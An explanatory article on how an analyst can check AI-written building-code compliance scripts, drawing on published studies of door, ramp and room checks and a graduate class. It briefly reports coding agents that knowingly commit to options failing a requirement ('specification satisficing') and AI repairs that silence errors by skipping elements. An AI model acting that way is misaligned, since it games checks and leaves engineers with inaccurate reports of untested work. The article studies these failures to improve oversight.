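# Checking AI-generated engineering scripts when the prompt writer is also the checker

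## What an AI-generated engineering script is and what checking one involves

An AI-generated engineering script is a short computer program that an AI model writes from a prompt, a request in ordinary language. Some scripts test a design against a safety or accessibility rule, and others calculate loads and stresses. The person who writes the prompt (the analyst) may be a practising engineer or a student and does not need to know how to program. That is a large part of the appeal, since much commercial checking software has built-in rules that users can do little to change.

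Often the analyst who wrote the prompt also runs the script, judges its output and decides whether to rely on it, and no second person reviews any of it. How likely the analyst is to catch a mistake depends heavily on where the mistake came from.

### A ramp check

Suppose an analyst has a digital model of a new clinic and wants to check that its ramps are gentle enough for wheelchair users. Corada's *2010 ADA Standards for Accessible Design Pocket Guide* quotes the US limit, set by the standards under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA): ramp runs "shall have a running slope not steeper than 1:12", which means at least twelve units of length for each unit of rise. The analyst asks an AI to write a script in Python, a common programming language, that checks whether every ramp in the model is no steeper than 1:12. The AI returns a few dozen lines of code, which the analyst runs on the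 clinic model. No error message appears, and the script prints one line of output: "All ramps compliant."

That line may be true, but it may also appear when one of the ramps is too steep. The mistake can be in the analyst's reading of the rule, the prompt, the code or the clinic model.

Part of the trouble is that engineers write slopes in several ways. The U.S. Access Board's *Guide to the ADA Accessibility Standards*, the responsible federal agency's own explanation of the rules, notes that a slope stated as a ratio can also appear as a percentage or in degrees. Corada gives the conversions:

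| Rise to length | Percent | Degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1:12 | 8.33 | 4.76 |
| 1:10 | 10 | 5.71 |
| 1:8 | 12.5 | 7.13 |

### What the script reads

A building model, usually called a BIM after "building information modeling", consists of objects such as doors, walls and ramps, whereas a drawing consists of lines that a person interprets. Each object, or element, has a type, a shape and a list of properties such as a width or a fire rating. Different design programs exchange these models in an open format, the Industry Foundation Classes (IFC), which the industry body buildingSMART maintains. Every element in an IFC file also has its own ID, which the format's page on *IfcGloballyUniqueId* defines as an automatically generated 128-bit number. Software writes this number as 22 characters. The IDs are important for checking. If a script prints the ID of every element it tested, instead of only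 "All ramps compliant", the analyst can look each one up in the model.

A stored property may also differ from the quantity in the rule, even when the names sound alike. In buildingSMART's *IfcDoor*, the overall width of a door is the width of a box around the door opening, and the designer may leave it blank. The ADA rule requires a clear width of at least 32 inches, which the U.S. Access Board measures from the door stop to the face of the door when the door is open 90 degrees. The stop and the open door take up part of the opening, so a script that compares the overall width with 32 inches will pass some doors that are too narrow.

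Engineers were automating such checks long before AI models could write code. In *Automatic rule-based checking of building designs*, Eastman, Lee and colleagues (2009) divided the work into four stages that later authors still use. First, someone interprets the rule by turning its wording into conditions that a computer can test. The second stage is preparing the building model by extracting the dimensions and properties that the rule needs. The program then runs the rule on the building elements and, finally, reports the results. In *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling*, Madireddy, Kim and colleagues (2025) used AI models to generate checks, such as one for door widths, and described interpretation as the most vital and complex of the four stages.

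In the clinic example, the analyst did part of the interpreting by choosing the rule and stating it in a sentence. The AI model did the rest and wrote the code for the other three stages, and the analyst saw only the report.

Writing a script also involves choosing how to report the results. *ARCHER* (Anand, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a system from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority for generating building checks, uses five labels for an element: pass, fail, exempt from the rule, needs a modelling error fixed first, and needs a person's judgement. A script with only the labels "compliant" and "non-compliant" has to put the last three kinds of element under one of those two or leave them out.

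### Where an error can enter

An error can first enter through the analyst's understanding of the rule. The ADA standards allow ramps steeper than 1:12 in existing buildings where space is short: up to 1:10 if the ramp rises no more than 6 inches, and up to 1:8 if it rises no more than 3 inches. An analyst whose last job was a renovation might remember 1:10 as the general limit and ask for that. The script then tests the new clinic against 1:10, as the prompt specified, and passes a ramp at 1:11. This is a missed violation, meaning that the script does not flag an element that breaks the rule. The opposite mistake, applying the 1:12 limit to a short ramp in an existing building when the exception covers it, produces a false alarm, meaning that the script flags an element that complies.

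An analyst can also misunderstand what a rule covers. Under the ADA standards, any part of an accessible route steeper than 5 percent counts as a ramp. A sloping corridor floor can therefore legally be a ramp even if nobody drew it as one, and an analyst who does not know this will not know to ask about the corridor.

The second place is the prompt, where the analyst knows the rule but does not put all of it into words. The analyst may mean "every ramp" to include sloping floors, while the generated script searches only for elements of the type "ramp". This can happen even with short, clear rules. Anand and colleagues take a requirement that each parking bay be 2.4 m wide and 4.8 m long, and show that it does not specify how to measure a bay. One designer models the bay as a solid, another as painted lines, and a third as an object with its width and length typed in. They compare four ways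 of measuring. Reading the typed-in width fails when the value is out of date. Drawing the smallest rectangle around the bay avoids that problem but fails on a skewed bay. None of the four gives the right answer where a column sticks out into the bay.

A more precise prompt helps up to a point, but Anand and colleagues point out that writing one requires a geometric vocabulary that many experts on the rules do not have. Someone who knows what a rule is for may be unable to tell whether the code measures the right thing.

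Third, the script itself can be wrong. IFC files store the slope of a ramp as an angle, while the ADA limit is a ratio. Suppose the clinic model stores angles in degrees, and the script compares them with 8.33, the limit in percent. Ramps at 1:10 and 1:8 are both too steep, but they pass because their stored values are 5.71 and 7.13. This silent failure is more dangerous than a crash because the script runs without an error and its output looks just like that of a correct script. If the script had instead compared degrees with 0.0833, the same limit as a decimal fraction, it would have flagged every ramp in the building, and the analyst would surely have noticed.

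Some silent failures contain no false statement. Anand and colleagues describe a small model with four parking bays, in which a column makes one bay too narrow. The script cannot work out that bay's clear width, so it omits the bay and reports correctly on the other three. An analyst who checks the reported bays finds no mistake, and the only sign of trouble is that the list has three entries instead of four. Anand and colleagues therefore score a script against every element that either it or the expert labelled, which gives this one three out of four.

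An AI model can write a wrong line of code even when it had the right one available. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) uses the term "specification satisficing" for cases in which a coding agent (an AI model that plans and writes code over several steps) considers an option that meets a requirement, then commits to one that does not, for a reason it finds acceptable.

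The last place is the data in the model. Late in a project, a designer may steepen a ramp from 1:12 to 1:10 to make room for a doorway but leave the slope property at the old 4.76 degrees. A script that reads the property then reports that the ramp complies. buildingSMART's documentation for *Pset_RampFlightCommon* says the geometry takes precedence when the two conflict, but that helps only if the script checks the geometry. Madireddy and colleagues list missing and incorrect model data among the persistent obstacles to all automated checking.

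The four kinds of error overlap. One could attribute the outdated slope to the designer, to code that used a property without checking it, or to a prompt that did not specify measured slopes. Sorting errors is still useful because a check that finds one kind can miss another.

### Two questions and two kinds of checker

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. For a generated script, verification means checking whether the script does what the prompt specifies, and validation means checking whether the prompt specifies the right thing. Course slides from UC Irvine, which take their formal definitions from a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm, phrase the two questions as "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" NASA uses nearly the same pair in its systems engineering guidance and adds that validation concerns what the customer intended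 in the environment where the product will work.

The script with the 1:10 limit passes verification because the code tests for the limit given in the prompt, but it fails validation because the clinic is a new building. The script that mixes up degrees and percent fails verification, however good the prompt was. By NASA's wording, the outdated slope is mostly a validation problem, since real building models contain outdated values and a useful script has to handle them.

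A self-check, meaning a check by the person who wrote the prompt, can be good verification. For example, the analyst can draw a test ramp at 1:10, which the script should flag, and run the script on it. An input like this, whose correct result is known beforehand, is a reference case. If the output is "compliant", the analyst has found the confusion between degrees and percent in a few minutes, without reading any Python. Measuring a few of the clinic's ramps directly in the model would also expose the outdated slope, provided the altered ramp is among them.

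But an analyst might mistakenly believe that the limit for new buildings is 1:10. This analyst measures a ramp at 1:11, concludes that it complies, gets the same result from the script, and trusts the script more than before. The hand check and the script are both wrong for the same reason, which makes this a shared error. Checking twenty ramps this way would not reveal the error, because the two results would match every time.

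Suppose, for illustration, that one analyst in ten misreads the rule. A self-check that relies on the same reading gives the same result whether that reading is right or wrong, so the chance of a misreading is still one in ten. If a colleague works out the limit afresh from the published standard, also misreads it one time in ten, and makes mistakes unrelated to the analyst's, both are wrong at most one time in a hundred. In practice their mistakes are probably related, because colleagues share training and office habits, and an ambiguous sentence can mislead them both.

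Gaps in the prompt are hard to find for a similar reason. An analyst who did not think of sloping floors when writing the prompt is unlikely to think of them ten minutes later when choosing test cases. Even an analyst who knows about sloping floors may miss the omission when rereading the prompt, because they fill in the missing words from memory.

An independent check comes from another person, or from a method that does not reuse the prompt, the script or the assumptions behind them. Involving a colleague is not enough if the analyst hands over the prompt and asks only whether the code matches it. The colleague can then verify the script but has no reason to question the 1:10. An analyst working alone gains some independence by going back to the text of the standard, including its exceptions, instead of relying on memory, but may well repeat an earlier misreading.

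The script's answer can also weaken the check that follows. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated aid reports, or to overlook what it does not report, without using other available evidence. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* describes it in both novices and experts. With generated checks, overlooking a violation that the script missed is the greater worry, because it gives nobody a reason to look. A false alarm tends to get a second look, since someone must either change the design or explain why no change is necessary.

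### What better coding models change

As of late 2026, AI models write very good code. In June, the technology news site The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 80.3 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real software engineering problems from public code repositories. Anthropic said the model could work on its own for longer than any earlier Claude model. Newer models have since overtaken it. A ramp check is a small job by comparison. Mistakes such as comparing degrees with percent should become rarer, and a good model may well measure the ramp's geometry without being told to.

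Better code doesn't correct a wrong limit in the prompt. A capable model might notice the mistake, reply that 1:10 applies only to existing buildings, and ask whether the clinic is new. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests similar behaviour, examining how well GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and other models clarify a client's incomplete requirements before they write the software. Such a question would help an analyst who had simply forgotten to mention sloping floors. It would help less if the analyst were sure of the wrong rule, since the answer would come from the same misreading as the prompt. The model may also have no reason to ask, because "no steeper than 1:10" is a complete instruction and many legitimate prompts contain limits set by other countries or individual clients instead of the ADA's.

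## A door-width check generated for a building model

The clinic's ramp script is imaginary, but similar scripts have been published. Madireddy and colleagues had AI models write Python scripts for 12 building rules. They ran the scripts in Revit, a widely used program for creating building models, on a model of a single-family house and, for eight of the rules, on a model of an office building. Ten of the 12 rules cite the International Residential Code (IRC), a set of rules for houses. The International Code Council publishes the IRC, and US states and cities adopt it, often with changes. The other two rules come from the Council's mechanical code and a textbook on foundations. The paper includes the rules as the researchers typed them and some of the scripts' output, so a reader can compare both with the building code.

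### The prompt and the error loop

The prompt template has eight parts. The first two give the AI a role (an expert Python developer who knows Revit) and a task (writing a script that checks a rule). The other six are, in order, the text of the rule, the software versions, general instructions, rule-specific instructions, the code format, and the intended users, who are construction professionals with basic Python knowledge.

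Most of the general instructions are meant to prevent crashes. One is to avoid f-strings, a Python shorthand for inserting values into text, because Madireddy and colleagues found that the version of Python they used in Revit did not support them. Another is to sort elements into a compliant list and a non-compliant list, which leaves no place for a door that the rule does not cover.

Rule-specific instructions name the parts of the building model that the script should read. They are necessary because designers define the same object in different ways. The AI must use Revit's category for stair railings to check guardrails, and the model's elevation levels to check ceiling heights. The door rule has no such instruction.

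The first prompt for the door rule produced a script that stopped with an error message. The researchers sent the message back to the AI, reworded the prompt and added warnings about particular mistakes until a script ran. They then made this loop part of their method, so that whenever Revit reports an error, the AI receives the details and revises the script. They say the loop handles "logical inconsistencies" too, but it can only return errors that Revit detects. If a script runs but tests the wrong doors, Revit reports no error and the AI isn't prompted to revise it.

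### What the success rate counts

To compare AI models, Madireddy and colleagues defined a success rate:

success rate (%) = (number of correctly executed scripts ÷ number of attempts) × 100

ChatGPT 4.0 needed six corrections on Rule 1, the door rule. Its seventh attempt ran, so its score was 1/7, or 14.3 percent. The other scores follow the same pattern: one divided by the number of attempts, or zero if no script ever ran. The comparison covers only Rules 1 to 5, and its results date from 2025:

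| AI model or product | Rules with a working script | Average corrections on those rules | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 5 of 5 | 0.6 | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek | 5 of 5 | 2.2 | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 5 of 5 | 3.4 | 23.7% |
| Perplexity | 4 of 5 | 5.0 | 14.4% |
| ChatGPT 4.0 | 5 of 5 | 6.8 | 13.2% |
| Gemini | 3 of 5 | 6.0 | 9.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0 of 5 | none | 0% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0 of 5 | none | 0% |

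The paper concludes that ChatGPT 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 were the most effective, although Grok and DeepSeek scored higher and also completed all five rules.

These figures don't show whether a script's verdicts were right. A one-line script that prints "All doors compliant" without opening the building model would score 100 percent if it ran the first time, while one that gave the correct verdict on every door after six crashes would score 14.3 percent. The formula measures how much work it takes to get a script running, which matters to an analyst with a deadline, but a crash is the one failure that nobody overlooks. Current models should need far fewer corrections than those of 2025, but a score near 100 percent would still not show that a script tests the right doors.

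Measuring correctness requires a list of the right verdicts, like the expert labels that Anand and colleagues used for parking bays. Madireddy and colleagues provide neither such a list nor a manual check of the same two buildings, although they write in their abstract that the system improves accuracy.

### Fourteen doors

The typed version of Rule 1 begins: "The minimum width of the required exit is 36 inches". It adds a net clear width of 32 inches and a minimum height of 6 feet 8 inches, or 80 inches. For the house, the script printed the ID, width and height of 14 doors under two headings, summarized here from the printout that Madireddy and colleagues published:

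| Number of doors | Width (inches) | Height (inches) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 157.48 | 108.27 | compliant |
| 1 | 98.43 | 84.37 | compliant |
| 1 | 84.65 | 84.37 | compliant |
| 2 | 70.87 | 84.37 | compliant |
| 7 | 30 | 80 | non-compliant |
| 2 | 15.748 | 80 | non-compliant |

The arithmetic is correct. Each door on the compliant list is at least 36 inches wide and 80 inches high, and each door on the other list is too narrow. The problem is that the typed rule concerns only "the required exit", while the visible lines of code collect every door in the model and set 36 inches as the minimum width.

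The difference matters because the code requires just one such door. According to Jaspector's *How many exterior doors are required from a house*, section R311.2 of the 2021 IRC requires at least one egress door (a door for leaving the building) in each dwelling. The corresponding section of California's residential code, *Means of Egress*, has the same requirement and adds that "Other doors shall not be required to comply" with the minimum dimensions. The required door must also open to a public way, yard or court, so it "has to be an exterior door", as a committee explains in the International Code Council's *ICC Committee Action Hearings* (2022), a collection of proposed changes to the 2021 code.

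At most one of the nine flagged doors can be the required exit, so at least eight of the flags are false alarms. The two narrowest doors are each 400 millimetres wide, which suggests they are cupboard doors or single leaves of double doors.

The house may have no lawful exit door, even though the script lists five doors as compliant. The 2021 code requires the exit door to be side-hinged, but the typed rule omits this condition and the printout does not show how any door opens. A door 157 inches wide and 108 inches high (about 4 by 2.75 metres) is the size of a garage door or a sliding glass wall. If all five wide doors slide, fold or lift, none of them qualifies, and the 30-inch doors cannot provide the required 32 inches of clear width.

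A script that followed the building code would give one verdict for the whole house on whether at least one exterior door meets every condition. It would also need the clear width, which is in the typed rule but missing from the printout. The clear width can be smaller than the width stored for a door, as the ADA example showed.

### The typed rules and the published code

The dimensions in the typed door rule are also wrong. Jaspector gives the 2021 minimums as 32 inches of clear width and 78 inches of clear height. The 36 inches may have come from a rule of thumb, since Building Code Trainer, a website that explains the codes, says a 32-inch opening needs a door at least 36 inches wide.

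An analyst who checked the typed numbers online might well find them confirmed. Another Jaspector page, about the 2018 edition, gives the required door size as 36 by 80 inches. But Building Code Trainer's summary of that edition gives a clear opening 32 inches wide and 78 inches high. The NC Office of the State Fire Marshal's *Exterior Egress Door Dimensions* (2019), an official interpretation of North Carolina's 2018 residential code, gives the same dimensions and adds that other exterior exit doors in the state must meet the height requirement but not the width requirement.

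Every door in this house is either far wider than 36 inches or narrower than 32, so correcting the wrong dimensions in the script would leave both lists unchanged. Running the script on the house could not expose the mistake. A reference case could expose it, such as a hinged exit door 35 inches wide with a clear opening of 32.5 inches. But an analyst who believed the minimum was 36 inches would expect this door to fail, see it fail, and conclude that the script worked.

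Rule 5 is much further from the code. As typed, it limits the window-to-wall ratio to a maximum of 25 percent and cites section R303 of the IRC. The part of that section on windows, as printed in the International Code Council's *Significant Changes to the IRC 2021 Edition* (2021), instead sets a minimum glazed area for habitable rooms of 8 percent of the floor area, with exceptions for rooms that have suitable mechanical ventilation and artificial light.

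A bedroom 12 feet square has a floor area of 144 square feet, so the code requires about 11.5 square feet of glass if no exception applies. Suppose the room has one outside wall, 8 feet high. A 6-square-foot window is too small, but the script passes it under the typed rule because it takes up only about 6 percent of the wall. A 30-square-foot window provides more than twice the required glass, but the script fails it because it takes up 31 percent of the wall.

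A limit of 25 percent may exist in an energy code or a local amendment. The typed rule includes the caveat that energy standards "might be covered under different codes or local amendments", which was a good reason to look up the cited section before asking for a script.

Rule 6 is out of date. It requires every dwelling to have one habitable room of at least 120 square feet, and every other habitable room except kitchens to be at least 70 square feet. In the building-code forum discussion *Can build it but not occupy it*, Vineyard notes that the 2015 edition removed the 120-square-foot requirement. The International Code Council's *2024 IRC Study Companion* gives only the 70-square-foot minimum, and Open Exam Prep's *Building Planning Overview* (2026) states that the 2021 edition has no 120-square-foot requirement. A rule like this is easy to get wrong from memory because it used to be correct.

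Other typed rules are more accurate. Rule 4 requires a ceiling height of 7 feet in habitable spaces and hallways. The 2021 text in *ICC Committee Action Hearings* gives the same figure but includes exceptions for sloped ceilings and beams.

Six of the eight rules that Madireddy and colleagues ran on the office building, including one about room sizes in a dwelling, come from the International Code Council's *2021 International Residential Code (IRC)* (2021), which covers only one- and two-family dwellings and townhouses of up to three stories. This doesn't matter for demonstrating that the scripts can run on a second model, but the six results can't be used to judge whether the office complies with the law, however good the scripts are.

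### Rules that the scripts only partly tested

Even where the typed rule is adequate, the script may test something narrower. Rule 3 requires guards at least 36 inches high on porches, balconies and other surfaces more than 30 inches above the ground or floor. As Madireddy and colleagues describe it, the script tests the height of each guardrail in the model. It would therefore flag a rail that is 1 inch too low but miss a porch 4 feet above the ground with no guardrail at all.

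The example of a flagged guardrail has the ID 654321 and two heights, 35 inches and a "guard height" of 32 inches, with no explanation of the difference. The ID might be genuine, but it looks like a placeholder. Searching for it in Revit would take a few seconds.

The ventilation rule for offices requires outdoor air at 5 cubic feet per minute for each person plus 0.06 for each square foot of floor. The script, as described, tests only the part based on floor area. An office of 1,000 square feet with ten people needs 50 + 60 = 110 cubic feet per minute, but the script would pass it at 60. The script also adds up the air from every diffuser in the room. In many offices that air is partly recirculated, so the total can be higher than the supply of outdoor air.

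The script made the same kind of mistake with room sizes as with doors. The typed rule requires at least one room of 120 square feet, but the script flags every habitable room smaller than that. In a house with rooms of 180, 110, 95 and 80 square feet, it would flag the last three, though none of them breaks the typed rule or the current code.

The prompt specified elevation levels for checking ceiling heights, and the script reported 9.84 feet (3 metres). If the upper level marks the floor above, that distance includes the thickness of the floor and any space above a suspended ceiling. The result for this house is probably still right, because the reported height exceeds the minimum by almost 3 feet. In a building with 7.5 feet between levels, the same script could pass a ceiling that is too low.

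### The AI-written report

Madireddy and colleagues also had an AI model turn Revit data into a short written report. The prompt asked it to analyze door widths "for compliance with building standards" and recommend changes, but did not state a minimum width. According to the report, most doors are 0.90 m wide and meet standard requirements. The typed rule requires 914 mm, so these doors fail it by 14 mm. Under the actual code, one of them could still serve as the exit door if its clear opening reached 32 inches (813 mm). The report may therefore contradict the typed rule but be right about the code by accident.

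The report then lists three doors as 0.70 m wide but recommends replacing or widening the doors that are 0.78 m wide. Both figures apparently refer to the same doors, so an engineer following the recommendation would not know which doors to look for. The printout for the house does not show which width is correct, because its narrow doors are 0.76 m and 0.40 m wide, and the paper does not state which building the report describes.

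### Where the errors entered

The table assigns each problem to one of the four places where an error can enter. Text that an AI writes about the results counts as part of the script. The last column gives the simplest self-check that would expose the problem.

| Problem | Where it entered | Self-check that would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong exit-door dimensions, window ratio and room size | Understanding | Only a fresh reading of the published code |
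| House rules for an office | Understanding | Only a look at what the code covers |
| No test for missing guardrails | Prompt | A test porch without a guardrail, if the analyst thinks of one |
| Elevation levels as a substitute for ceiling height | Prompt | Measuring one ceiling in the model |
| No minimum width in the request for a report | Prompt | Comparing the report with the typed rule |
| Verdicts on every door | Script | Looking up a few flagged doors |
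| 120-square-foot minimum for every room | Script | Comparing one flagged room with the typed rule |
| No airflow for people | Script | Calculating one room by hand |
| Both 0.70 m and 0.78 m for the same doors | Script | Reading the report closely |
| Missing or wrong room names and boundaries | Model data | Comparing the script's room list with the floor plan |

Some of these assignments are debatable. The table attributes the extra verdicts to the script because the typed door rule mentions the required exit. But the prompt did not explain how to recognize that door in the building model, where it may not have been labeled. A better script would have reported that it could not tell which door was the required exit, instead of judging all 14.

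The analyst can find errors in the script most easily, by comparing its output with the typed rule and the building model. Errors in understanding are harder to find because a self-check based on the same wrong rule gives the same result as the script, as with the 1:10 ramp limit.

A checker can overlook an error they are able to find. Madireddy and colleagues wrote the prompts, ran the scripts and judged the output, and they present the door printout as a success. They explain that users can locate the non-compliant elements by searching for a door's ID in Revit, but they do not remark that an exit-door check had flagged doors less than 16 inches wide. This went unremarked even though the paper had seven authors, who revised it before the journal accepted it. However, they wanted to show that AI models could produce working Revit scripts, and nobody was going to build or approve a house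 based on these verdicts, so they had less reason to look up the doors than someone who needed a permit.

### The authors' own limits

Madireddy and colleagues describe their system as semi-automated because a person still has to run each script in Revit and help correct errors. They acknowledge that they tested only 12 rules on two buildings and that newer AI models might do better. They also note that the system relies on well-structured building models with precise data, which real projects may lack, and suggest checking and repairing the data before running any compliance script.

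That concern is well founded. If the house model had marked the required exit door, the script could have tested only that door. But better data would not correct the 25 percent window limit or update the 120-square-foot rule, and the paper does not list errors in the typed rules among its limitations.

For future work, they propose an AI agent that would write, run and debug the scripts in Revit without user intervention. This would spare the analyst the tedious work of passing error messages back and forth. But unless the analyst still reviewed the results, nobody would question why a 15.7-inch door was on a list of failed exits.

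## A graduate class that wrote prompts and checked the results

Four of the researchers behind the door-width check also studied how students coped with the same kind of work. Their subjects were 55 graduate students in a building-modeling course taught over two semesters at the University of Houston. In a preprint, *Integrating Generative AI in BIM Education*, Sahraoui, Kim and colleagues (2025) wrote that the "students acted as both prompt engineers and compliance analysts". A journal version published in May 2026, *Generative AI for Education in Infrastructure Systems* (Sahraoui, Kim and colleagues, 2026), reported that students who used AI detected violations better than students who checked by hand. The two versions conflict on whether any students checked by hand.

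### The assignment

The building model represented a four-story outpatient clinic with about 1,100 walls, 700 doors and six stair cores. The rules came from the 2018 International Building Code and NFPA 101, a fire-safety code.

The course described in the preprint has two lectures of about three hours each. One covered checking by hand, in which students choose a rule, prepare views of the building model, find the elements the rule covers, compare each with the rule, and record the failures. The instructor demonstrated this on escape windows, which needed a clear opening at least 24 inches high and 20 inches wide, no more than 44 inches above the floor. The other lecture covered prompts and generated scripts. Each student then prompted an AI model of their choice to write scripts for five rules, on parapet height, corridor width, ceiling height, slab thickness and load path (the unbroken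 route by which a structure carries its loads to the ground). Most of these rules compare a dimension with a limit, but a load path depends on how the parts of the structure connect, which is much harder to test with a short script.

The students ran the scripts in Revit, looked up the flagged elements by their IDs, inspected them and documented what they found.

The instructor gave the students a sample prompt about stairs. It asked the AI to explain whether the script took its measurements from stored properties or from the geometry, which is useful to know because an outdated property can hide a violation. But the prompt also told the AI to list "only stairs that do not meet the requirements", so a student could not detect a skipped stair by counting, as they could with the omitted parking bay.

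The journal version describes two checks that the instructor taught. Students were to find each flagged element in the model and compare the reported values and verdict with the element's properties and geometry. The instructor also encouraged them to give the same problem to a second AI model, such as Claude or Gemini, and compare the outputs, although two models can make the same mistake. In interviews, students said they used both checks and that these helped them spot suspect results. Sahraoui and colleagues do not report how many errors either check found.

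### Repairs by the same AI

The scripts rarely worked the first time. One student needed "four or five prompt revisions", and many found the error messages hard to interpret. Students without a programming background often asked ChatGPT to repair the script it had written. The course materials encouraged this with a sample follow-up prompt in which the student pasted in the error message, or described the incorrect output, and asked the AI for causes and solutions. The course included no introduction to Python, and in the preprint Sahraoui and colleagues give this as one reason many students depended on AI without understanding the scripts.

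As in the door-width study, sending error messages back to the AI fixes crashes but not wrong logic. A repair can also turn a crash into a silent failure. Suppose a script stops at a door that has no stored width. The AI could fix this by measuring the door's geometry or by skipping every door without a width. Both repairs remove the error message, but the second leaves those doors untested. A student who cannot read Python and sees only the flagged doors cannot tell which repair the AI made.

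The students used AI models from 2024 and 2025. Current models can run and repair a script before the analyst sees it, so the analyst may never learn that some doors had no width.

### The scores

The journal version compares 27 students who checked by hand in fall 2024 with 28 who used AI in spring 2025. A single rater scored every submission from 0 to 100 on four learning outcomes:

| Learning outcome | Manual group | AI group |
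|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the building code | 83.2 | 84.6 |
| Detecting violations | 68.5 | 85.3 |
| Accuracy of the method or script | 65.9 | 88.4 |
| Reflecting on the method | 78.4 | 80.1 |

The differences in violation detection and method accuracy are far too large to be due to chance, but the other two are small enough that they could be. The top row, which the article calls "code interpretation", refers to the building code, and nobody tested whether the students could read their Python scripts.

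Sahraoui and colleagues conclude that AI may help students carry out a check without helping them understand the rule. This would matter for self-checks, because a person who misreads a rule can make the same error in the prompt and the check. However, the AI group was no worse at interpreting the rules.

The score of 85.3 for detecting violations is a mark on a grading rubric, not the percentage of violations the students found. The article does not list the clinic's actual violations, so a reader cannot work out how many the students missed or how many of their flags were false alarms. The marks for method accuracy are even harder to compare, because one group described a manual procedure and the other submitted prompts and scripts. That difference also weakens the blinding of the rater, because a Python script in a submission would have made the student's group obvious.

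### Two accounts of the same class

Sahraoui and colleagues posted the preprint on July 6, 2025, after both semesters had ended. In the limitations section, they wrote that all the students had used the AI method, with no manual-only group for comparison, and recommended that future studies include one. Ten months later, the journal version had a manual-only group from fall 2024.

Both versions describe 55 students at the same university over two semesters, under the same ethics approval number, so they very probably describe the same people. Much of the data matches too:

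| | Preprint (2025) | Journal version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Students who used AI | 55 | 28 |
| Students who only checked by hand | none | 27 |
| Assignment | Five rules, such as corridor width | At least three stair provisions |
| "Moderately" open to new technology | 23 (41.82%) | 23 (41.82%) |
| Found it "moderately" easy to identify violations with AI | 20 (36.36%) | 20 (36.36%) |
| Average frustration (1–10) | 6.25 | 7.0 manual, 5.5 AI |

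The percentages fit a total of 55, since 23 ÷ 55 is 41.82 percent. They do not fit the 28 students in the AI group, where 11 students would be 39.3 percent and 12 would be 42.9 percent. The survey had three such questions with five possible answers each, and all 15 counts are the same in both versions. One of the questions was how easily the AI method identified non-compliant elements. Students who had only checked by hand could not have answered it from their own assignment. The manual group also gave "script accuracy" an average of 4.2 out of 10, and the article does not explain which scripts they were rating.

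The average workload ratings match. Combining the journal version's two groups gives a mean frustration of (27 × 7.0 + 28 × 5.5) ÷ 55 = 6.24, against 6.25 in the preprint, and the other five ratings also agree to within 0.05. But the spread of the answers differs. The preprint gives a standard deviation of 2.67 for frustration, while the combined groups would have one of about 1.8. Data cleaning could have changed the spread, but it would be surprising if it left all six averages almost unchanged.

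The preprint may have described the fall students wrongly. Perhaps they did check by hand and answered the survey questions based on a demonstration of the AI method. Or the preprint may be right and the journal version wrong. The journal article doesn't mention the preprint or explain the difference, and the journal's page for it showed no correction in early June 2026. The data are available from the authors on request and might settle the question.

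Until someone settles it, the group comparison is weak evidence that AI helps students detect violations. Even if the journal version is entirely accurate, the comparison is limited because the groups came from different semesters, students were not randomly assigned, and the AI group began with more knowledge of AI models and slightly more familiarity with rule checking. The reports of students asking an AI to repair its own scripts are more reliable, because they appear in both versions and do not depend on a comparison.

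### What a check of the flagged doors can find

The clinic's 700 doors are a good way to see what the first of the two taught checks can achieve. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that 40 of the doors break a rule about width, and that a script flags 30 doors, of which 25 really do break it:

| | Breaks the rule | Complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 655 | 670 |
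| Total | 40 | 660 | 700 |

A careful student looks up all 30 flagged doors, finds five false alarms and removes them. The student has screenshots showing that the remaining 25 doors all break the rule. The report still omits 15 of the 40 violations, which the student could not have found by checking only the flagged doors.

Checking the flagged doors can hint at violations the script missed. If the script reports a width of 30 inches for a door that measures 34, it is measuring the wrong thing, and it may be passing narrow doors for the same reason. A student who asks what caused the false alarm, instead of just deleting it, might find the other 15. But a script can also miss violations without producing any false alarms, and then the flagged doors give no hint.

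### Sampling the doors that passed

Someone has to check doors that the script did not flag to find the violations it missed. Checking all 670 would defeat the purpose of the script, so the obvious compromise is to check a random sample.

Suppose the student picks 30 of the 670 at random. The chance that the first door is not one of the 15 missed violations is 655/670. If it isn't, the chance for the next door is 654/669, and so on. The chance that the whole sample contains no missed violation is therefore

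655/670 × 654/669 × … × 626/641 ≈ 0.50

So checking 30 extra doors, which is as much work as checking the flagged ones, gives about an even chance of discovering that the script misses anything. Checking 60 raises the chance to about 76 percent, and reaching 95 percent takes about 120 doors, or two hours at a minute per door.

A sample with no violations also doesn't rule out that the script missed many. If it had missed 60 violations instead of 15, a random sample of 30 unflagged doors would still contain none of them about 6 percent of the time.

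Choosing doors deliberately can work better than choosing at random, because scripts tend to make the same mistake on every similar element. For example, all 15 missed doors might be double doors, missed because the script compares the combined width of both leaves with a limit meant for one leaf. A clinic with 700 doors may have only a few dozen types, and checking one of each type would then be certain to expose the problem. Doors just above the limit and doors with missing properties are also worth checking. A random sample is still useful for finding problems that nobody expected, such as one door whose stored width is out of date.

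Neither kind of sample exposes a wrong limit that the student believes, as with the 1:10 ramp.

### Planted violations

Planting violations is usually faster. The analyst copies the clinic model, changes some doors in the copy so that they break the rule, and runs the script on it. Each changed door is a reference case, so the script should flag all of them. One planted double door with leaves that are too narrow would reveal the mistake behind all 15 missed violations, and it would take a few minutes instead of two hours. Adding a few doors that only just comply can test for false alarms in the same run.

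The planted doors should be of different kinds. Ten single doors, all 6 inches too narrow, test little more than one would. A better set might include a door a quarter of an inch too narrow, a double door, a door with no stored width, and one whose stored width doesn't match its geometry. An analyst who forgot double doors in the prompt may also forget to plant one, so it is better for a colleague who hasn't seen the prompt to choose the planted doors.

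Planted violations can lead an analyst to underestimate how many real ones a script misses. Suppose the analyst plants ten and the script flags eight. If the script also catches 80 percent of the real violations, the 25 it found suggest a total of 25 ÷ 0.8, or about 31, so it missed about six. In this example, it actually missed 15. The estimate is too low because the planted doors were easier to catch than the real ones.

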